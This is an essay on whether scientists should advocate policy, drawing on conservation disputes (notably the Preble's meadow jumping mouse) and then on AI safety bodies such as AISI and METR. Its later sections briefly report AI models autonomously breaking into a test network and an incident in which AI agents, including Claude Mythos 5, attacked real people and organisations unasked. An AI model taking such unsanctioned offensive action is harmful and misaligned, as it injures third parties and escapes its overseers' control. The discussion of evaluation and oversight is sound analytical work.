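The topic and the particular proposal affect a scientist's credibility more than whether the scientist makes a proposal at all. People accepted proposals for weather alerts, solar rebates and greener gardens, but objected to compulsory injections and, slightly, to nuclear power. A proposal seems to damage credibility most when people dislike it and it would affect them personally.

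Naming a specific policy doesn't seem to reduce a scientist's credibility by itself. The post about coal didn't harm Dr Wilson's credibility, and van Sebille and colleagues report that 74% of Americans and 70% of Germans in the study by Cologna et al. thought climate scientists should actively advocate specific climate-related policies. But the people who agreed may have had different policies in mind, and some might object if a scientist recommended one they disliked.

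Expectations may also affect credibility. Beall and colleagues describe an experiment by Rabinovich, Morton and Birney in which a persuasive message from a climate scientist raised trust in him among people who had been led to expect persuasion and lowered it among those who expected only information. If this holds outside the laboratory, surprise causes some of the loss of trust. A biologist who tells a hearing at the start that she will end with a recommendation should then lose less trust than one who presents herself as a neutral expert and then asks for a logging ban.

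The Dutch researchers picked garden tiles partly because the subject is relatively uncontroversial, and they say a more controversial one might lower a scientist's credibility. Their result may therefore reflect the topic as well as the country, since people in the Netherlands are perhaps less divided over science than Americans are. The experiment doesn't show how Dutch readers would react to a professor who wanted to close farms to reduce nitrogen pollution.

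Finally, the researchers measured different things. The nine-item score gives a third of its weight to goodwill, on which advocates tend to do well. Cologna et al. asked about objectivity, on which advocates did badly. The researchers who surveyed the Northwest asked what people wanted scientists to do, which concerns roles rather than trust. So the public can approve of advocacy and still see advocates as less impartial, and each side of the conservation dispute can cite the finding that supports it.

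### The people nobody asked

No scientist in these experiments asked people to give something up for a threatened species. The nearest case is Dr Wilson's proposal to limit building on the coast, which raised his credibility, but most respondents had nothing to lose from it. In conservation, a few people often make most of the sacrifices, and their views can have little effect on a national average.

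Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of respondents own land on the coast, and that the proposal makes them rate Wilson 2 points lower while everyone else rates him 0.3 points higher. His average rating would rise by 0.95 × 0.3 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.185 points. The researchers would report that advocacy had increased his credibility, even though the people whose cooperation he needs trusted him less. Lackey worries about the loggers and irrigators who would bear the costs of protecting owls and salmon, and a national sample contains very few of them.

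None of these studies tested whether officials also trust an advocate's data less, though the agency managers in the surveys were the least enthusiastic about advocacy. Officials might not, since they often know a scientist for years and can check her forecasts against what happened. But they also have more to lose than the public does if they rely on a scientist who has slanted the evidence.

Nearly all the experiments tested a single message from a single scientist. Kotcher's respondents didn't think less of scientists in general after reading one Facebook post, but this hardly shows what would happen if most biologists campaigned for years. Van Sebille and colleagues suggest that continual activism by climate scientists might raise their credibility over time. It might also convince conservatives that climate science is aligned with the Democratic Party. Short experiments can't show which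 effect is more likely.

The fictional scientists were also a narrow group. Kotcher's team portrayed Dr Wilson as an older white man, and a co-author of Kotcher's writes in The Conversation that women and non-white scientists may have less freedom to advocate. Van Sebille and colleagues recommend repeating their experiment with a woman's name. Until someone does, young women in conservation science shouldn't assume that they can advocate as freely as Dr Wilson.

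A better test for conservation would take place in a county where people disagree about a real forest. Researchers could show commissioners, loggers and other residents the same forecast for the owls, and add an open recommendation to half the copies. They would then ask whether the biologist seems honest and impartial, and how many owls people expect to be left in ten years. Lackey's main fear is that people will stop believing the data, and the answers about owl numbers would show whether the recommendation had that effect.

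## What separates open advocacy from bending the science?

People who disagree about whether scientists should advocate often agree about how scientists should do research. In 1996 Tracy and Brussard warned that advocacy in scientific journals could turn science into dogma. A letter in reply, *An African Conservation Agency's Perspective on Advocacy* (1997), defended advocacy but endorsed an earlier statement by Brussard and others that the goal is "unbiased experimental design", not science without values. It is harder to say what a scientist who has taken a side must do to stay unbiased, and how others could tell whether she has.

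### Laying out the argument

Nelson and Vucetich think scientists have a duty to advocate, but that their advocacy must be "justified" and "transparent". Advocacy is *justified*, in their sense, when the advocate clearly presents her whole argument, from premises to conclusion, including the premises about values. It is *transparent* when she uses arguments she believes are sound rather than ones she merely expects to persuade people.

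Justified advocacy can therefore be mistaken. Nelson and Vucetich say scientists mainly risk presenting a premise as objective or widely accepted when it isn't, and failing to state a value premise. Laying out the argument makes such mistakes easier to find. In their own argument for a duty to advocate, for example, they state the most disputable premise separately, so readers can see exactly where to disagree.

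Transparency is harder to check because it depends on what the advocate believes. The RSPB used bird flu to argue against the trade in wild birds. Flu wasn't its real reason for wanting a ban, but it may well have thought the argument sound. Nelson and Vucetich don't say whether an advocate who has two sound arguments may give only the more popular one. A stricter rule would require advocates to say which premises their recommendation depends on.

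### Abuses of evidence

Noss, who thinks conservation biologists should be advocates, lists what they must not do. In his view, scientists have let their biases control them if they:

- seek out data to support a conclusion they have already reached
- cite only the literature that agrees with them
- ignore conflicting evidence
- become dogmatic in their opinions
- fabricate or alter data, which he considers the worst

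Lackey could accept every item, but some are much easier to detect than others. Anyone who knows the literature can spot selective citation, while detecting altered data usually requires the original records. A biologist who wants a frog listed as threatened could survey only streams where she expects to find no frogs, and still report every count accurately. To notice the bias, readers would have to ask how she chose the streams.

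Noss says the key to honest advocacy is a willingness to question one's own assumptions and change one's mind when the evidence is compelling. This seems right, but that willingness is hard to observe, because a scientist who has never met compelling evidence against her view looks much like one who would ignore it. We learn more if she has published results that hurt her own side, or has said in advance what would change her mind. For example, she could say she will stop recommending fences around ponds if frog numbers haven't risen after five years.

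### Borrowing from medicine

Garrard et al. think conservation scientists worry too much about advocacy and should learn from health researchers, who treat it as a normal professional skill. They define advocacy as supporting or objecting to a particular position, proposal, policy or decision. They agree with Pielke that scientists should widen the range of policy options, but think a scientist who does this can also say openly which option she prefers.

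One of the three parts of their model is disclosure, which they take from qualitative research. A public health researcher who interviews teenagers about drugs might tell readers about his own experience with drugs and his belief that the media exaggerate how common drug use is, since these could affect what he asks and how honestly the teenagers answer. Garrard et al. don't think ecologists need to reveal as much, especially in papers with many authors. They suggest that ecologists start by asking themselves how their lab's research culture and their funders' values have influenced them, and how their own values and prior beliefs affect their methods and interpretations.

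Another part is a more organised way of turning research into policy. In the early 1990s medical researchers founded the Cochrane Collaboration to produce systematic reviews, which gather all the relevant studies on a question. Garrard et al. say this wasn't enough, because facts "do not speak for themselves", and new disciplines have since developed to get medical findings into practice. Systematic reviews are also a good defence against one of the abuses on Noss's list. If a review has found twenty studies of a fishing ban and an advocate cites only the four that favour it, her opponents can easily point out the other sixteen.

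The remaining part is support from professional bodies, which can set an example and protect scientists who fear reprisals. Garrard et al. mention the American Medical Association, which campaigned for seat belts and against smoking, and Hot Topics, an online resource from the Ecological Society of Australia that summarises research relevant to environmental policy. The medical example is the less useful of the two for conservation, because many people want to keep fishing but few want more road deaths.

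### Agenda-driven science

Peery, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *The conundrum of agenda-driven science in conservation*, also support advocacy, which they call essential for environmental conservation and even for humanity. They object to scientists who misuse the scientific process to promote particular conservation outcomes. They define agenda-driven science as "intentionally engaging in activities outside of professional norms to promote desired outcomes", whether when producing research or spreading it. They fear that growing polarisation will tempt some scientists to do this to "win" a conflict, and that this practice will erode the credibility of science.

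Under this definition, an owl biologist who publishes her data and then campaigns for a logging ban isn't doing agenda-driven science. She would be if she hid the counts that weakened her case because she wanted the ban. If she writes "degraded" without thinking about it, she might be advocating in Lackey's sense, but she isn't doing agenda-driven science, because she doesn't intend to break any norm.

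Because the charge refers to intention, it is difficult to prove and very easy to take personally. The paper criticised researchers who opposed logging on federal land where spotted owls live, and they wrote a rebuttal. As quoted in *Let's Discuss the Rebuttal to the Peery et al. Agenda-Driven Science Paper* (2019), a post on a forest policy blog, they called the paper a personal attack and said it questioned their motives. They also stated their values openly, writing that "ecological science and conservation biology principles" should drive the management of national forests, rather than timber production.

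Then they questioned their critics' motives, suggesting that Peery's group might suffer from funding bias because of its long financial relationship with the US Forest Service, which sells timber. They also quoted a message in which a member of the group said a "neutrality agreement" prevented uses of certain owl data that could seem antagonistic to the agency. The blogger, who had worked in the Forest Service's research branch for years, agreed that personal attacks don't belong in journals. But she thought the remark about funding itself sounded like an attack on almost everyone who accepts the agency's research money.

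Critics would usually do better to object to the conduct and leave out the motive. A paper that omits half the relevant studies misleads readers whether its author wanted to save owls or was careless. Motive matters for predicting what the author will do next, because a careless scientist's errors should go in both directions, while an advocate's will tend to favour her cause. But readers can look for that pattern in her papers without knowing what she intended.

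### The mouse wars

The dispute over Preble's meadow jumping mouse shows how little an accusation of advocacy can settle. Scott and colleagues used the dispute to introduce their count of advocacy in journals. The mouse lives beside streams in eastern Colorado and southeastern Wyoming. The zoologist Krutzsch described it as a separate subspecies in 1954, from 11 specimens, only four of them adults. In 1998 the US Fish and Wildlife Service listed it as threatened, mainly because farms, houses and businesses were replacing its habitat.

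In December 2003 the Denver Museum of Nature and Science released a study by the biologist Rob Roy Ramey and colleagues, who concluded that the mouse wasn't a distinct subspecies. According to High Country News, Wyoming, which had paid for much of the study, immediately petitioned the Service to end the mouse's protection.

The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *12-Month Finding on a Petition To Delist the Preble's Meadow Jumping Mouse* (2005) describes how Ramey's team compared Preble's mice with a neighbouring subspecies, the Bear Lodge meadow jumping mouse:

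- They sequenced mitochondrial DNA, which mice inherit from their mothers. All four variants they found in Preble's mice also occurred among the 16 variants in Bear Lodge mice.
- They repeated the nine skull measurements that Krutzsch had used. Three differed significantly, but only one of these matched a difference he had described.
- They searched the literature for ecological differences and found none.

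If Ramey was right, the Service had listed the mouse in error. In February 2005, before any journal had published the study, the Service proposed to end the mouse's protection. By the Service's count, five of 14 expert reviewers supported the study and its conclusions, three leaned towards support, and six were critical or sceptical. The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, quotes a 2007 internal memo in which the Service acknowledged that Julie MacDonald, a political appointee, "was involved in the decision to move forward" with the proposal.

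A scientist can accept a finding and reject the policy that others attach to it, as David Hafner did. In his *Review of Ramey et al*, he found the case against the subspecies convincing, but the Service reports that he thought the combined population of Preble's and Bear Lodge mice was still imperiled. In a later review, Hafner (2005) wrote that he had "disagreed strongly" with Ramey's view of what the finding meant for conservation and had disliked the report's "preachy" tone.

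*Animal Conservation* published Ramey's study in August 2005. In January 2006 a government team led by the geneticist Tim King reported the opposite, that the mouse was distinct. That August, Andrew Martin (2006) attacked Ramey's paper in *Animal Conservation* in an article titled *Advocacy dressed up as science*, and the next article accused the critics under almost the same title. Some people called the dispute the "mouse wars", according to a newspaper account quoted by Media Matters (2007).

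By then people were accusing almost everyone of bias. The Service's *Final Rule To Amend the Listing for the Preble's Meadow Jumping Mouse* (2008) summarises the public comments. Some said Ramey's studies were unreliable because Wyoming had funded them, or that his conclusions strayed into policy. Others said King had a history of naming unwarranted subspecies and worked for a sister agency of the Service. Commenters also accused local peer reviewers of political motives, so some reviewers declined to take part in later rounds. When the Service hired an independent institute to run an expert panel, commenters said the panel was rigged.

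These accusations didn't establish whether the mouse was distinct. Checking the samples and data was more useful. King's team couldn't reproduce several of Ramey's key DNA sequences, and the panel found evidence of contamination in the original data. Ramey had relied on museum specimens, whose DNA is often fragmentary and easily contaminated. The Service concluded that contamination was probably the main reason the two teams' mitochondrial results differed, though it acknowledged other possible explanations. Contamination isn't on Noss's list of abuses, because an honest scientist can make that mistake. Knowing that Wyoming had paid for the study gave people a reason to check the data, but it didn't show whether the data were sound.

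Values could have influenced the standard of proof. Biologists don't agree on a single test for a subspecies. Ramey's skull test required measurements to classify at least 90% of specimens correctly, with high confidence. Another widely used rule requires that at least 75% of one population be distinguishable from nearly all of the other. The tests aren't directly comparable, but choosing how strict to be involves inductive risk, because a strict test may leave a real subspecies unprotected and a loose one may cost landowners money for nothing. Ramey's team later said that without the disputed samples, one genetic result would "just exceed our threshold" for a valid subspecies, but the mouse still fell far short of passing another of their tests.

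In 2008 the Service ruled that the subspecies was valid and kept its protection in Colorado, where development threatened its streams, but removed it in Wyoming. The side that won the scientific argument therefore didn't get all the protection it wanted. Malaney and Cook (2013), in *Using biogeographical history to inform conservation*, later found that the region's mice belong to a single lineage extending far to the north, and called for the taxonomy to be reexamined. In Pacific Legal Foundation's *Petition to Delist the Prebles Meadow Jumping Mouse* (2017), Ramey joined ranchers' and home builders' associations in asking the government to end the mouse's protection. He was by then an open advocate, but this doesn't show that he bent his research fourteen years earlier.

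### Three ways to close a fishery

The difference between open and hidden advocacy is easier to see in a single recommendation. Suppose some biologists study the cod in a bay where 200 people fish for a living. They estimate the risk that the stock will collapse within ten years (all the numbers here are invented):

| Policy | Risk of collapse |
| --- | --- |
| Keep fishing as now | 40% |
| Halve the catch | 18% |
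| Close the fishery for five years | 10% |

The biologists want officials to close the fishery. They could write any of these:

- *Stealth advocacy*: "Cod stocks in the bay are dangerously low. The scientific evidence shows that the fishery must close for five years."
- *Conditional finding*: "If the goal is to keep the risk of collapse below 15%, then the fishery must close for five years, which would reduce the risk to 10%. Halving the catch would leave it at 18%."
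- *Open advocacy*: "We recommend closing the fishery for five years. This would reduce the risk of collapse to 10%, compared with 18% if boats halve their catch and 40% if nothing changes. We think the extra safety is worth the lost income, partly because we value the cod and the seabirds that eat them for their own sake. Someone who cares more about the fishers' livelihoods could reasonably prefer to halve the catch."

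A fisher who reads the stealth version can't tell what would count as safe or whether the biologists considered anything short of closure. If he disagrees, he seems to be disputing the science, even though he may accept every number in the table and simply be willing to live with an 18% risk.

The conditional version lets him say so. It also lets another biologist rerun the forecasts and an official ask about a different option, such as closing only the spawning grounds. Scott and colleagues recommend this form. Noss prefers similar wording, but he would have scientists name the goals and then explicitly recommend an option for reaching them.

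But a conditional finding can still hide advocacy. Only closure meets a goal of 15%, while halving the catch would meet a goal of 20%. If the biologists chose 15% because it requires closure, they have steered the decision even though their statement is true. The fisher can see the goal but not why they chose it. The biologists could prevent this by giving the results for several goals, as Wilhere recommends, or by using a goal that officials had already set.

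The open version gives readers the most information, so they can check the forecasts, compare the options and reject the value premise. They can also test how much the recommendation depends on each reason. If it turns out that the seabirds can live on herring, an official can ask whether the biologists still want the closure. But he can't check whether they have given their real reasons or whether, for example, they also dislike the company that owns the largest boats.

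### What scientists can't disclose

All three versions use the same forecasts, so wording the recommendation more openly doesn't correct any errors in them. Suppose the biologists left out an old survey that found plenty of cod, because its crew used an unusual net. If they had included it, the risk from halving the catch would have been 12%, which meets the 15% goal without closing the fishery. Leaving it out may have been correct. But perhaps they would have included the survey despite the net if it had found very few cod. They may not know this, in which case they can't disclose it.

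Most of the standards depend on what a scientist believes or intends, so they don't rule this out. The biologists believe their argument is sound, which makes them transparent in Nelson and Vucetich's sense. They haven't broken any norm on purpose, so they aren't doing agenda-driven science. They may have ignored conflicting evidence, which is on Noss's list, but they would say they had a good reason to exclude it.

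Disclosing the biologists' values helps the fisher only a little. Once he knows they love seabirds, he has a reason to suspect that 18% is too high, but he doesn't know by how much. He might discount it to 12% or to 5%. If the biologists were careful and 18% is the best estimate, any discount makes his estimate worse. Garrard et al. recommend disclosure but admit that "no amount of self-checking or personal reflection" can make a scientist's judgements free of values.

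They rely instead on a community of scientists with different values and backgrounds, an idea they take from Longino. Their example is primatology, where most researchers before the 1970s believed that males dominated primate societies. Women who entered the field asked different questions, used different methods, and found evidence that overturned the accepted view of dominance. The men hadn't necessarily been dishonest, and they probably couldn't have found the problem by examining their consciences.

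The mouse case worked in a similar way. For decades the subspecies classification had been based largely on Krutzsch's 11 specimens, and a state that wanted the mouse off the list had a better reason to pay for a new test than people who wanted it protected. King's team then had good reason to check Ramey's work. This kind of checking depends on somebody wanting a different answer, and that person may have to come from outside a field where nearly everyone wants to save the cod. Such checking is also slow. More than two and a half years passed between the release of Ramey's study and the panel's report on the contaminated samples.

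Officials may not be able to wait that long to make a decision about a fishery, but the biologists could give all their data, including the old survey, to a scientist who works for the fishers. If his estimate is 12% and theirs is 18%, officials should see both figures.

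## What roles do AI safety researchers play in policy today?

Some AI safety researchers already give second estimates of this kind. The companies that build the most capable AI systems assess how dangerous those systems are, and outside groups test the systems or check the assessments. These groups include the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the British government, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Both resemble Pielke's science arbiter when they answer factual questions. But AISI has also started to warn ministers and propose how companies should work, which is harder to fit into his scheme.

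### Can it break in?

The British government founded AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and described its job narrowly. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) stated that its mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI. The institute "is not a regulator", would not label any system safe, and would not be responsible for release decisions, according to the same document.

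AISI's test of three OpenAI models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy fits this description. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the question, which was whether a model could find and exploit a way into a well-designed network on its own when nobody had planted a weakness in it. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports the results:

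| Model | Completed runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (older) | None | – | – |

AISI said the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models had reached the level of hacking ability the company calls "Critical". AISI was acting as an arbiter here, because OpenAI had defined the category and AISI reported whether the evidence fit it, much as a government biologist reports whether a mouse meets the legal definition of a threatened species. The advice in Constantin's account came from a different agency, the National Cyber Security Centre, which told organisations to reassess their defences. OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks before AISI published anything, so the published result could inform network defenders but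 not the decision to release the model.

AISI disclosed that, for this test, it had switched off the safeguards meant to stop the public from using the models for hacking, that nobody was defending the network, and that a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. The results are therefore good evidence of what the models can do, but they don't settle broader questions that a legislator is likely to ask, such as how many more companies criminals will break into next year.

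Lackey might still complain about the wording. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote on social media that the models "blew through" the test and that AISI had expected it "to hold for a lot longer". "Blew through" means the same as "broke in every time" but is more alarming. The second remark is useful because officials learn from it that AISI's forecast was wrong, and they may want to trust its next one a little less.

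Pielke's arbiter answers the questions that decision-makers ask, whereas AISI designs many of its own tests. Its choice of tests can influence what ministers worry about. AISI's publications include a pilot study of how much AI helps people with common tasks at work, but far more of them concern hacking, biological risks and models that misbehave, as one would expect given its mission. A minister deciding how strictly to regulate AI also needs to know what people would lose if the rules delayed a useful system, and will have to get much of that information elsewhere.

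AISI can also test only what companies let it see, because it has no legal power to make them share their models and relies on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In Pielke's restaurant story, AISI would be a concierge who can inspect only the kitchens that invite him in. He may describe those accurately, but a guest shouldn't assume that the others are as clean.

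In one case AISI had to report on itself. During a routine hacking test in July 2026, AI agents took what AISI called sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI published an incident report, then an investigation of why Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had carried out an attack that nobody asked for. AISI was clearly right to disclose this, but it had chosen to run the test with internet access, so it was answering questions partly about its own conduct, which an arbiter does not normally do.

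### From testing to warning

On 30 November 2026 AISI published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), in which its two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, brief Burnham on the growing risks. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes its main points. The directors write that AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". They believe, though they "remain highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They write that current safety techniques have significant limitations, and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate" for much more capable systems.

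Burnham used the letter to argue for an international agreement. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he wants the G20 countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. Together, his statements and AISI's make an argument much like the one about Lackey's bird:

1. On the current course, AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it.
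2. Humans must always keep control of AI systems.
3. So governments should agree on guardrails.

AISI supplied the first step of the letter's argument and an elected politician supplied the second, which is roughly how Lackey wants scientists and politicians to divide the work. Burnham also passed on the uncertainty by reading the words "highly uncertain" to a parliamentary committee. The conclusion is still vague. Someone could accept both steps and disagree about whether governments should limit how fast companies develop AI, require outside inspections or pay for more safety research, and the first step can't settle that disagreement.

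In the letter, the directors act most like the sentinel that Fossen describes, who gives a warning and leaves the response to others. The letter doesn't fit neatly into any of Pielke's roles. It goes well beyond test results, so it isn't ordinary arbitration, although one could say that a prime minister is entitled to ask how worried he should be and to get a frank answer. The directors also don't compare policies or recommend one in the passages that The Straits Times quotes.

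Even a warning can contain a value judgement. Whether safety techniques are "adequate" depends on how much risk people will accept, and the same is true of whether an owl population is adequate. The level of risk people accept may not matter much in this case. If there is no reliable evidence that the techniques would work at all on far more capable systems, they fail even a lenient standard.

AISI had come closer to advocacy in October with *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which sets out the technical practices AI companies "most urgently" need and says they could later inform formal standards. AISI adds that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements". It has no power to mandate them anyway, and the paper still recommends practices to companies.

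Lackey would probably allow recommendations like these if AISI stated the goal each time. Burnham had already committed Britain to work towards principles and standards for developing AI securely, so AISI was advising on how to reach a goal the government had chosen, as a biologist does when a committee has announced that it wants to save a salmon run. But developing AI securely is a much vaguer goal than saving the salmon, and AISI has to decide what it requires.

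AISI is also due to publish details of new international standards for governments to discuss. Governments can reject its proposals, so it doesn't determine regulation. But AISI, which the government founded to measure AI systems, now also helps write the standards for judging them. A government biologist who both counts owls and drafts logging rules is in a similar position. Combining the two jobs makes sense because few other people in government understand the systems well enough. If the standards turn out badly, though, some companies may start to doubt AISI's measurements too.

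AISI calls itself "a mission-driven research organisation", nearly the same phrase Meine, Soulé and Noss used for conservation biology. Its stated purpose is to inform governments "so they can keep the public safe", which hardly anyone opposes. But according to its founding document, safer AI would also "pave the way for increased adoption", which the document presented as a benefit to Britain. Someone who thinks people already rely on AI too much would disagree. The document does at least state this value openly, as Soulé's postulates did.

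The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says the institute's findings help companies make decisions about deploying their systems, and give the public "visible proof" of the country's commitment to responsible AI. The same findings therefore serve as evidence for policy and as advertising for the government that pays for them. This needn't distort the research, since a government can show commitment by publishing alarming results as well as reassuring ones.

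### METR's second opinions

METR often starts from a claim that somebody else has made. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks from its own models, and METR reviews them. In October 2026 Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. (A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers or users don't want.)

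METR published two more documents in November. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerned the danger that AI will speed up AI research too much for people to manage. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measured how much AI had already sped up the company's research.

| Document | Question | METR's answer | Anthropic's control |
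| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October review | Was the risk from misalignment low in July 2026? | Probably, mainly because the models' abilities were limited | Could veto or redact the review; made no redactions |
| November review | Was the catastrophic risk from automated research low for the models of 15 July? | Yes, but they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold | Could redact non-public information |
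| November assessment | How much faster are Anthropic's models improving? | About twice as fast on well-specified tasks as from March 2024 to October 2025, probably mostly because AI helps with the research | Redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

None of these answers includes advice on what a government or company should do. METR does sometimes suggest improvements to the reports. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), an earlier review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, found the evidence generally clear but said more analysis would help in places. Journal referees give much the same kind of advice, and people don't call them advocates for it.

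METR can agree with a conclusion and still find the argument for it weak. Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was probably low, but called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to the company's safeguards or training. This helps officials decide when to review the risk again, since a risk that is low because models are limited should be reassessed before they become more capable, while one kept low by strong safeguards can wait longer.

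Like "threatened", the word "low" depends on a judgment about how much risk is acceptable. Suppose two officials both believe that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance (an invented number) of causing a catastrophe this year. One may call that low, while the other may think it far too high for a product that most people could live without. METR can tell them whether Anthropic's evidence supports a particular estimate, but its expertise in testing models doesn't help it decide which official is right.

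Thresholds attach consequences to such judgements, which was Adler's complaint about the Clean Air Act. Anthropic's safety policy also has thresholds, although the company wrote them itself. Five days after METR's November review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. The timing shows how close an arbiter's work can be to a company's decision, though it doesn't show that METR changed Anthropic's mind.

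Nelson and Vucetich want advocates to set out their whole argument. METR isn't advocating anything, but it can't always do this. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which may well be a good reason, but readers can't check evidence they haven't seen. METR partly makes up for this by publishing a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know which parts of the argument they have to take on trust.

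Access also varied a great deal. Jurkovic and colleagues describe the October review as "relatively lightweight" because they based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. For the November assessment, Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data. The October review resembles a scientist reading a colleague's paper, while the November assessment is more like King's team going back to the mouse samples. An official who hears only that "METR agreed with Anthropic" wouldn't know which kind of review METR had done.

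For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR also assessed the misalignment risk from AI agents that AI developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part. If an outside group applies the same method to all four companies, none of them can choose the standard that makes it look best.

### Inside the companies

AI companies' own safety researchers write some of the reports that METR checks. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the models that Anthropic was offering to customers in summer 2025. They concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. They described the report as practice for obligations that the company's safety policy might later impose.

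Pielke's scheme has no obvious place for them. Like arbiters, they answer a factual question, but the main decision-maker they inform is their employer, which sells the product they are assessing. They are a bit like biologists employed by a company that owns a dam, who know the dam better than any visitor but would have to tell their own managers if it was killing the salmon. Two colleagues of Bowman's team reviewed its report, METR reviewed it separately, and Anthropic published both reviews with it, so readers didn't have to rely on the team's word alone.

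The report was about the company's own models, so it wasn't advocacy for a law. Company leaders do discuss laws. Before his speech about the letter, Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind. His office says he pressed them on what they were seeing in their own research, how concerned they were about the pace of progress, and what governments should do.

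These questions call for different roles. The first is about facts that hardly anyone outside the companies has, and someone who answers it well acts as an arbiter. The last is about what policy to adopt, so anyone who answers it is an issue advocate, and the policy Amodei proposes would bind his own company. There is nothing wrong with giving both answers in one conversation, but a prime minister who finds Amodei well informed about Anthropic's research may trust his policy proposals more as a result, just as a professor's title can lend weight to her view of what a forest is worth.

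Amodei also makes public proposals. The Straits Times reported one to put a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. This is open advocacy, since everyone can see what he wants and who employs him.

Outsiders can accept a company's facts without accepting its preferred policy. After Anthropic warned about AI in September 2026, Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) responded that people should take the warning seriously but not use it as cover for entrenching American AI companies or escalating rivalry with China. David Hafner responded similarly to the study of Preble's mouse.

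### A report that recommends nothing

The International AI Safety Report is AI safety's closest equivalent to IPBES. The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned it, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), came out in February 2026 with contributions from more than 100 experts. It describes itself as a synthesis of the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how to make it safe.

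The rule against recommendations is older than the report. The British government promised in its 2023 paper that the report would make no "policy or regulatory recommendations" but would help to inform policy making. The opening pages of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) state that neither the report nor its advisory panel endorses any particular policy or regulatory approach. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (updated 2026) says that the report makes no *specific* policy recommendations, which would allow a general one, such as that governments should do more.

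Governments have less control over the AI report than over IPBES summaries, which they have to approve. Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD each nominated somebody to the report's advisory panel, but the panel gave only technical feedback, and the experts had full discretion over the content. So a government can't remove a finding it dislikes. But a minister can dismiss the report more easily than an IPBES summary, because her government never approved it.

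People might call the report an honest broker because it recommends nothing, but Pielke asks for more than restraint. Suppose a minister wants fewer criminals to use AI for hacking. A broker would give her a list of options:

- make no new rules
- require outside tests before a company releases a powerful model
- let victims sue the developer
- allow only approved users to have the strongest models
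- spend the money on better defences for hospitals and banks

For each option, the broker would estimate the effect on attacks, the cost, and what ordinary users would lose. The report's mandate was to summarise existing research and identify priorities for further research. That work would supply much of the evidence for a list of options with these estimates, but producing the list was not part of the mandate. Its mandate makes the report closer to an arbiter than to a broker, though nobody gave it one precise question to answer.

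A summary of evidence can also suggest that governments ought to act. In *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview with Transformer from before the report came out, Bengio said that AI was advancing much faster than people's ability to manage its risks. For example, he said that AI's ability to help hackers had grown far faster than people's ability to detect and stop it, and mentioned attackers, allegedly backed by the Chinese state, who had used Anthropic's Claude Code in late 2025.

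This is a factual claim, but it's hard to test because abilities and safeguards are measured in different units. If a model completes twice as many hacking tasks as it did last year and a filter catches 80% of misuse instead of 70%, it isn't obvious which has improved more. The attackers' success is better evidence than a comparison of how fast each is improving, since it shows that the safeguards failed on a particular occasion.

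Bengio concluded that this "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". He didn't name a policy, so he followed the report's rule if it covers only specific recommendations. The remark still resembles the general call for action in Kotcher's experiment, which didn't hurt the scientist's credibility, so it probably does little harm to Bengio's.

### Bengio in two capacities

In the same interview, Bengio did say that he wanted governments to reach an international agreement. Transformer notes that he said this as a researcher and not as the report's chair. He said an agreement was "in the rational interest of various countries" because each wants the others to follow some rules, and he compared this with the way countries have managed nuclear risks.

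This is open advocacy, though very general. It also rests on a claim about international politics, on which a computer scientist has no special authority. Countries signed treaties on nuclear weapons, but several built the weapons anyway. Someone who accepts everything Bengio says about the dangers of AI could still doubt that rival governments would keep an agreement, and a diplomat might be a better judge of that than anyone who worked on the report.

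Bengio separates the two roles in writing. He states his preference for an international agreement under his own name, while the report endorses no policy. Lackey asks scientists to say when they step outside the scientific role, and Bengio seems to do that. The change of role shows again in Transformer, where Bengio says he doesn't know whether anyone will work out how to align AI before it transforms society, and that he is putting all his energy into the problem.

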